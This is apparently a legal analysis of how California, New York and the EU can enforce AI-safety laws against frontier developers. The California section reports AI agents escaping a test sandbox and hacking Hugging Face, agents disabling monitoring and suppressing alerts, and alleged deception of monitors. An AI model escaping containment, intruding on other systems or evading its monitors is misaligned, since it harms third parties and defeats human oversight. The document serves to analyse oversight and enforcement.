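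A court might still doubt that a false report to a regulator is a business practice that the statute covers. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the company's published framework promised continuous monitoring, customers had relied on that promise, and the company was breaking it.

The maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 350-D Civil penalty* (2023), so it would take 200 violations to reach $1 million. A court could easily find more than 200 violations if it counted each misled customer, but would not if it counted each false statement.

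### What can New York enforce now?

Neither the Attorney General nor the DFS office can enforce the RAISE Act before 1 January 2027. The registration portal is already open, and DFS has told large developers to register by that date. Until then, a developer that has not registered is not breaking the law and cannot incur daily fines. Infobae reported that a state spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would pursue companies that do not register.

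The 30-day deadline for quarterly summaries comes from DFS guidance. National Law Review's guide to the Act, written after mid-November 2026, mentions no proposed regulations. Guidance generally has less legal force than a regulation, so a developer that filed on the 31st day could argue that it had not violated the Act. It is also unclear whether developers must file a summary by 30 January 2027 for the last quarter of 2026, when the Act was not yet in force.

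Both of New York's enforcement bodies are still recruiting. In September 2026, the DFS office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Other DFS staff were already working on the Act. On 17 November, Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the Act. Later that month, Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that her office was looking for attorneys to staff the unit.

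Until January, Attorney General James must rely on other laws. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists, in addition to her general powers, New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. She might use them against a company whose model broke into someone else's computers, but they do not require developers to send summaries of catastrophic risk to the state.

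James has also asked people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. These reports could help her detect false summaries once the RAISE Act is in force. She could not use them to seek a penalty under the Act for something a developer did in 2026, though she might be able to use them under the older laws.

New York may eventually adopt stronger powers. Governor Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to have one.

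### The invented case in New York

In version (a), the admitted lapse, the maximum penalty is $1 million in both states, if this is the developer's first violation in New York. The admission is more likely to reach the Attorney General in New York than in California, because New York's DFS office must consider sending it to her.

In versions (b) and (c), the false or missing summary comes after the lapse in monitoring. The maximum in California is $2 million. In New York it is therefore $4 million, unless a court decides that "subsequent" requires an earlier finding. The developer owes each state a separate summary, and both Attorneys General could sue, for a combined maximum of $6 million. New York's Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to correct or file the summary, but a false summary is no easier to detect in New York.

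In version (d), the developer has again committed no violation, so New York's Attorney General cannot seek a RAISE Act penalty and the DFS office cannot order it to stop using the model. The office can still send the summary to the Attorney General or another government body. The Attorney General might then make the ambitious argument that continuing to use the model is an unfair practice under the consumer-protection statute, because it exposes people to serious harm they cannot avoid. The developer would reply that it had disclosed the danger as the RAISE Act required, and that legislators had chosen not to prohibit the use of dangerous models.

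## How has California acted when safety problems came to light?

In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He alleged that OpenAI had violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Both claims are based on laws much older than SB 53. Nine months earlier, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 itself, and there is no public sign that Bonta acted on that accusation.

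### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 came into force. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level at which its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for extra safeguards.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of these safeguards, specifically those against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its overseers or hiding its abilities. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring them for any model with High cybersecurity capability. If that reading is right, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.

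OpenAI told Fortune magazine it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, but judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The Midas Project argued that this evidence was too weak to rule the ability out.

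Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office may have looked into the release privately and decided not to sue.

In a lawsuit, a court would have had to decide what an ambiguous promise required, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting one. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they tend to read penalty laws in the defendant's favour. OpenAI's good faith would not have settled the matter, because SB 53's good-faith exception does not cover a failure to follow a framework.

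The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. If OpenAI had explained its decision only in a confidential summary to OES, nobody outside the company and the state government could have compared its explanation with the framework.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI accepts the basic facts of the July attack. It was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

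In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

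Bonta and OpenAI disagree mainly over whether the company should have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

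That reply might make OpenAI look no more careless than its competitors. But if AI labs knew before July that their models behaved this way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, according to The Vanguard (2026). Around 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, and announced it in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, four months after the attack.

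### Did OpenAI have to report the attack to the state?

If the attack was a critical safety incident, SB 53 required OpenAI to report it to OES within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, so the report would have been due no later than 5 August.

On the public facts, the attack probably did not meet the definition. Nobody has reported a death or injury, which rules out the clauses on stolen model weights and on loss of control. The clause on catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without human oversight, but the harm seems to have been far below its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

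That leaves the deception clause, which does not require harm. The state would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself to get around its controls or monitoring. Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone, and the agents used the stolen credentials against Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, the Associated Press reported, but he would need evidence that the agents in this attack did so.

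The clause also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This would not help OpenAI much if it was testing the models' hacking skills rather than their honesty.

Finally, the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's comments would help the state on this point. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "work around technical controls", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

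A later discovery may fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If an agent used deception to do this outside a test, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell OES even though nobody was hurt.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported any of these events to OES. OpenAI's list of its responses to the Hugging Face attack includes notifying the affected organisations and publishing technical reports, but not filing a report with the state. That omission proves little, because incident reports are confidential. The first yearly summary from OES could indicate whether the office received any reports in 2026, but not which companies sent them.

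An attack by hundreds of uncontrolled agents may therefore have fallen outside SB 53's reporting rule for frontier AI incidents. If so, Bonta could not seek a penalty under that law for a missing report, however serious he thought the attack was.

### Is SB 53 part of the lawsuit?

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials take action against public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims without mentioning SB 53, and the reports from the Associated Press and NPR do not mention it either. The Act could still support the case, because the state can base an unfair-competition claim on the violation of another law without naming that law on the title page.

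None of these reports explains the choice of older laws. Bonta's earlier announcements also suggest that SB 53 was not the main focus of his investigation. When he announced the subpoena, the California Department of Justice said it was ready to enforce two other new AI laws, on companion chatbots and on toys containing chatbots, but did not mention SB 53. In September he had said he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer-protection, antitrust, data-security, privacy and civil-rights law, according to a POLITICO report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

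Some of Bonta's allegations could support an SB 53 claim. He says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate SB 53 only if those policies are part of the company's published frontier AI framework. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, which SB 53 prohibits if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

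Bonta may have left SB 53 out of the lawsuit because it offers only a penalty. He wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Difficulty in proving that SB 53 applies is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI was the first company publicly known to have passed both of the Act's thresholds. Bonta could also ask the court for permission to add an SB 53 claim later if he finds a clear violation in the company's documents.

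### What do the older laws offer, and what must the state prove?

The table compares SB 53 with the two laws that Bonta used.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state can sue | Large frontier developers | Any business | Anyone who creates a public nuisance or helps to create one |
| What the state must prove | A missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares |
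| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Court orders | None | Injunction, return of money or property, surrender of profits | Order to end the nuisance |
| Exception for honest and reasonable false statements | Yes | No | Not applicable |

Bonta is asking for the $2,500 penalty against each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, whom the state can identify later.

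#### Unfair competition

The state wins an unfair-competition claim if it proves that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

To show a fraudulent practice, Bonta must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. He does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. He alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while failing to notice that agents had escaped.

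OpenAI could reply that its assurances were too general to mislead a reasonable person, or that they described its released products and not its experiments. But according to NPR, it has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight of its experiments, that admission would make the promise hard to defend.

To show an unlawful practice, the state treats a breach of another law as unfair competition. Bonta alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, so he may be relying on laws against hacking. Those laws usually apply to people who act knowingly. OpenAI would probably argue that no employee knew about the attack while it was happening, and that information held only by its software does not count as the company's knowledge.

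The Attorney General could argue that a developer's breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice under California's unfair-competition law, and ask for an injunction, which SB 53 itself does not provide. The court might then order the company to file a missing summary or follow its framework. A similar argument succeeded in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), where California's Supreme Court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had removed their right to sue under that law directly.

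This route would matter most for confidential filings. In version (b) of the invented case, a claim of fraudulent practice would be weak because the public never sees the false summary and so cannot be deceived by it. A claim of unlawful practice would avoid this problem if SB 53's ban on false statements covers filings that only OES reads. In version (a), the Attorney General could bring a fraud claim over the lapse itself, because customers could read the promise of continuous monitoring.

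The test for an unfair practice is less settled. Many courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, so the state can challenge conduct that no specific rule prohibits. This balancing also makes the outcome hard to predict, because OpenAI can argue that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public.

Private parties can use the Unfair Competition Law too. On 12 November, four days before the state sued, four nonprofits brought their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties.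 If they meet that condition, they might also be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly, because the Act reserves only its penalty for the Attorney General.

#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of testing in that way.

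OpenAI's strongest answer may be that the Hugging Face attack was a single event that mainly affected one company and is now over. The state would reply that similar incidents have continued and that future attacks could hit hospitals or power grids. The court would then have to decide whether the risk of future attacks is itself a nuisance, or whether the state must wait for wider harm.

California's courts have sometimes applied nuisance law to dangerous products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But the lead paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, whereas OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. To justify an order,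 the state will probably need to show that the danger remains.

The nuisance claim also matters for version (d) of the invented case, in which the developer honestly reports a grave risk and SB 53 offers no remedy. If Bonta's argument succeeds, he could ask a court to restrict the model because using it endangers the public. That case would still be harder than the one against OpenAI, because the model in version (d) has not attacked anyone.

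### The dispute over the subpoena

Bonta accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" his investigation. The complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some incidents only in general terms. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to NPR, the state also alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

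OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He described OpenAI's work since July as "an extensive and transparent effort", citing a detailed technical report the company had published and an independent report it had commissioned.

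These accounts are partly compatible. A company can hold briefings and publish long reports while withholding the logs and internal messages that investigators asked for. A subpoena also lets the state choose what to ask for, instead of relying on what the company chooses to describe in briefings.

OpenAI gave the state some information it had not published, including its count of more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing. The state may still be right to call the written answers thin, because a total gives little detail about each incident. But Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena he announced in September. Companies often answer broad subpoenas in stages, so OpenAI may have had more documents to hand over.

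No court has decided whether OpenAI's answers were adequate. The state can ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena, but no such request appears in press reports of the dispute. The lawsuit now also lets Bonta seek the documents through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened.

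The Attorney General would need to use the same general subpoena power to obtain the records behind an internal-use summary. A developer could respond with redacted records and summaries, and the Attorney General might have to go to court before seeing the evidence.

### Where the case stands

The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, but it reported no new step in the case.

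The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, according to Myrow. If OpenAI and California settle, the company might agree to better monitoring without a judge deciding whether the older laws cover unsafe testing of AI models.

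## What can the European Commission order a developer to do, and what can it fine?

The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI model, and can fine the developer for refusing. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives its state that power.

The Commission can also impose fines without a judge's permission, though a developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

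When a filing worries the AI Office, it can take the steps in this table, and it will usually start with the mildest.

| Step | When it is available | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | At any time | Probably a formal request |
| Information request (Article 91) | When the Commission needs information to assess compliance | Fine |
| Evaluation with access to the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | Fine |
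| Requested measure (Article 93) | Depends on the kind of measure | Fine |
| Interim measure | When there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage | Unclear |

The Future of Life Institute describes the power to fine as free-standing, so the Commission could fine a developer for breaking the Act without first requesting any measure.

### Dialogue and information requests

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions in which its staff question a developer about how it manages risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice". The office held these dialogues for a year before its enforcement powers began, and it expects to hold more now. It may use its formal powers when a dialogue is not enough.

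Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can formally request the technical documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must answer, and is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it.

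These conditions affect how far a developer can be punished for lying. Article 101 puts supplying false information in the same clause as ignoring a formal request. A developer that lied in an informal discussion could therefore argue that the clause covers only answers to formal requests, especially as nobody had warned it about fines. The Commission could reply that the words "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" contain no such limit. It can avoid the argument by repeating the question in a formal request.

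A developer may be able to refuse some questions. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but could not force it to admit an infringement. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, a developer would have to hand over its monitoring logs but could decline to say whether it had broken the law.

Even so, Article 91 gives the Commission a stronger power than anything in SB 53. If a developer replied to an Article 91 request with blog posts and redacted documents, as OpenAI allegedly did in California, the Commission could treat the answer as "incomplete" and fine the company for that alone.

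Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and national authorities can ask the Commission to investigate.

### Evaluating the model

The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the developer of breaking any rule.

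*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

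The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could see which tests the evaluators were running. CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer and internet companies, objected in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), that developers need these logs for security. The objection has some force, because the Act requires developers to protect the most capable models against cyberattacks, and the theft of a model would be harder to detect without logs.

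The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider their ties to any developer, including contracts in the previous 12 months. CCIA Europe complained that the draft rules gave developers no formal way to object to an expert. The final text lets developers submit "reasoned observations", but the Commission still decides.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than obtaining access. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the supply of independent evaluators as even more limited. It also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

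### Three kinds of requested measure

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- **Compliance:** the developer must take appropriate steps to meet its obligations.
- **Mitigation:** the developer must reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- **Restriction, withdrawal or recall:** the developer must limit the model's availability on the EU market or remove it.

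In the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's power to request compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. The provision does not mention Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects those risks, but to get the problem fixed, it may have to evaluate the model and then request mitigation.

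The Commission could take a long time to request mitigation because it must first complete an evaluation, and a developer's own alarming report does not count as one. The report would still give the evaluators a good idea of where to look.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall have no such precondition. Article 93 requires only that a measure be necessary and appropriate, so as worded it could allow the Commission to request a withdrawal without an evaluation or an infringement. But a court would probably expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission would need to explain why a milder step, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, was not enough.

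A developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off European customers within hours. A recall is close to impossible if the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model. The Commission's power also covers only the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe while continuing to sell it in the United States and use it internally.

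### Is a "request" binding?

Article 93 does not expressly require a developer to comply with a request. The Future of Life Institute derives the obligation from Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission. Article 101 supports the view that compliance is mandatory, because it lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with a requested measure.

A request is therefore binding in practice, but the Commission cannot remove the model itself. A rich developer might decide to pay the fine and keep selling. In competition cases, the Commission can then impose a periodic penalty payment, a charge for each day that a company disobeys. Article 101 mentions these payments when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but it neither expressly lets the Commission impose them nor sets a daily rate. The Commission might have to start a new fining procedure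 for each period of refusal.

The wording also affects when a developer can go to court. EU courts generally hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. If a developer contested a withdrawal request immediately, the Commission might argue that the request was not binding and the case was therefore premature. But that argument would make it harder for the Commission to justify fining the developer for ignoring the request.

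### Binding commitments

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

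Both parties have reasons to settle. The Commission gets safeguards sooner and avoids a dispute over whether its request was justified. The developer helps design the safeguards and avoids a finding that it broke the law.

The penalty for breaking a binding commitment is less clear than it should be. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a measure the Commission requested, but it may not cover a commitment, which the developer offers. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen fining proceedings it had closed and fine the developer for any original infringement. If there was no infringement, the Commission might have to request the same safeguards under Article 93 and wait for the developer to refuse before imposing a fine.

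### Can the Commission keep a model off the market immediately?

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as preventing a model from being sold in the EU, before it has finished investigating. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie" finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that an infringement appears likely on a first look at the evidence.

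The provision on interim measures sets no limit on how long a measure may last. It applies only "before opening proceedings", which read literally means the Commission loses the power once it formally starts a case that could lead to a fine. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to argue that a developer that ignored one had breached its duty to cooperate.

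#### The industry's objections

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the provision. It argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, a general EU law on enforcing product rules, allow such measures only against AI systems, which are finished products, not the models inside them. Banning a model could disrupt every product built on it, and the association thought a ban might be technically unworkable for open-source models. It also objected that developers would have no right to be heard.

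The complaint about hearings is weaker, because Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission must therefore normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission could ban a model first, but it would then have to hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

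#### Does the AI Act authorise this power?

The more serious objection is that the Commission gave itself this power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, passed the AI Act. The Commission then wrote the Implementing Regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither mentions interim measures. The Implementing Regulation's introduction explains its rules on access, hearings and time limits, but not its rule on interim measures.

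In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a European job-search network, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use an implementing act to fill in the details of a law but not to supplement or amend it. A power to ban a product seems to go beyond filling in details. EU legislators could also have granted that power expressly. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, expressly allows the Commission to order interim measures, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

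The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is *Camera Care* (1980). The competition rules of the time did not mention such measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. The Commission could make the same argument about a model that might cause a disaster during a year-long investigation.

But the Court later limited that power in *Ford* (1984), when it annulled an interim order because the Commission could not have imposed the same requirement in its final decision. Under the AI Act, the Commission's final power over a dangerous model is to "request" its withdrawal. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission cannot order a withdrawal, even temporarily. The Commission would have to reply that its requests are binding.

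The developer has the stronger case, although judges may be reluctant to strike down an emergency power in a real emergency. The order would stay in force unless a court suspended it, so even a legally doubtful ban could keep a model off the market for some time.

### Fines under Article 101

The European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the fining rule as amended up to 27 July 2026. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently:

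- infringes the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four, so a developer that lies to the Commission risks as large a fine as one that neglects a systemic risk. The maximum is 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million and €15 million for smaller ones. Christoph's article describes a lower maximum, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

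#### Intent and negligence

The Commission has to prove at least negligence, which California's Attorney General does not have to do in a case about a missing document. Negligence would probably not be hard to prove when a large company has missed a clear deadline, but the requirement would protect a developer that took reasonable care and was still wrong.

EU law is also clearer than SB 53 about whose knowledge counts. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company without showing that its management knew about the infringement. If engineers know that monitoring is off while the compliance officer reports that it is on, the company probably cannot escape a fine by arguing that the officer did not know.

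#### How much, and how?

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any binding commitments and any promises the developer made in a code of practice. The fine must be proportionate but large enough to deter.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. The Commission's draft allowed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. It also asked for exceptions to the page limit, which the final rules do not provide.

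Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a frontier model behaves, but the developer knows its model far better than the Commission does and will usually have been answering questions for months by then.

The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. A case about a frontier model could easily take as long, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

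#### Time limits and appeals

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continued, from the day it ended. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, such as sending an information request or inviting the developer to a structured dialogue. Even with restarts, the total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. CCIA Europe wanted the period to pause during these steps instead of restarting, but the Commission did not adopt this.

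The Commission can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the decision was based on false or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

A developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

By 24 November 2026, the Commission had sent information requests, but there was no public report of a model evaluation, a requested measure, an interim measure or a fine.

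Until August, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring, Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access after August if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The summer's hacking incidents gave the office an early reason to use its powers. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026).

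#### The first binding requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so the 29 August date in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* appears to be wrong.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, covering how developers secure their models, whether independent experts test them, and how developers monitor them once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

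The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. These requests were about copyright and have little to do with catastrophic risk, but they suggest that developers that stay out of the dialogues are more likely to receive a formal request.

#### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Five days later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents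 voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

All the companies answered the August requests. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

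Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The "investigation" that Euronews reported in October was therefore probably information-gathering, not a formal case that could lead to a fine. It is also unclear from her remarks whether the November questions were formal requests under Article 91. If they were not, the companies could argue that a misleading answer would not expose them to a fine.

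Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. Failing to report an incident could lead to a fine, but only if the incident was "serious" as the Act defines it. She suggested that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Not knowing could help a developer deny that it intentionally hid an incident, but it would also support a finding that the developer negligently failed to monitor its models.

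Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

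#### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

OpenAI and Anthropic may object that the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and according to Constantin, some lawyers think this exemption means the Commission has no power over the companies' tests. The objection is strongest for models not yet released, including one of the two in the Hugging Face attack.

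The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of their most capable models as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. The exemption also fits poorly when a model is already on sale and its developer is still testing it. The AI Office seems confident of its position, since its first requests asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. No court has ruled on the point.

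#### Older models

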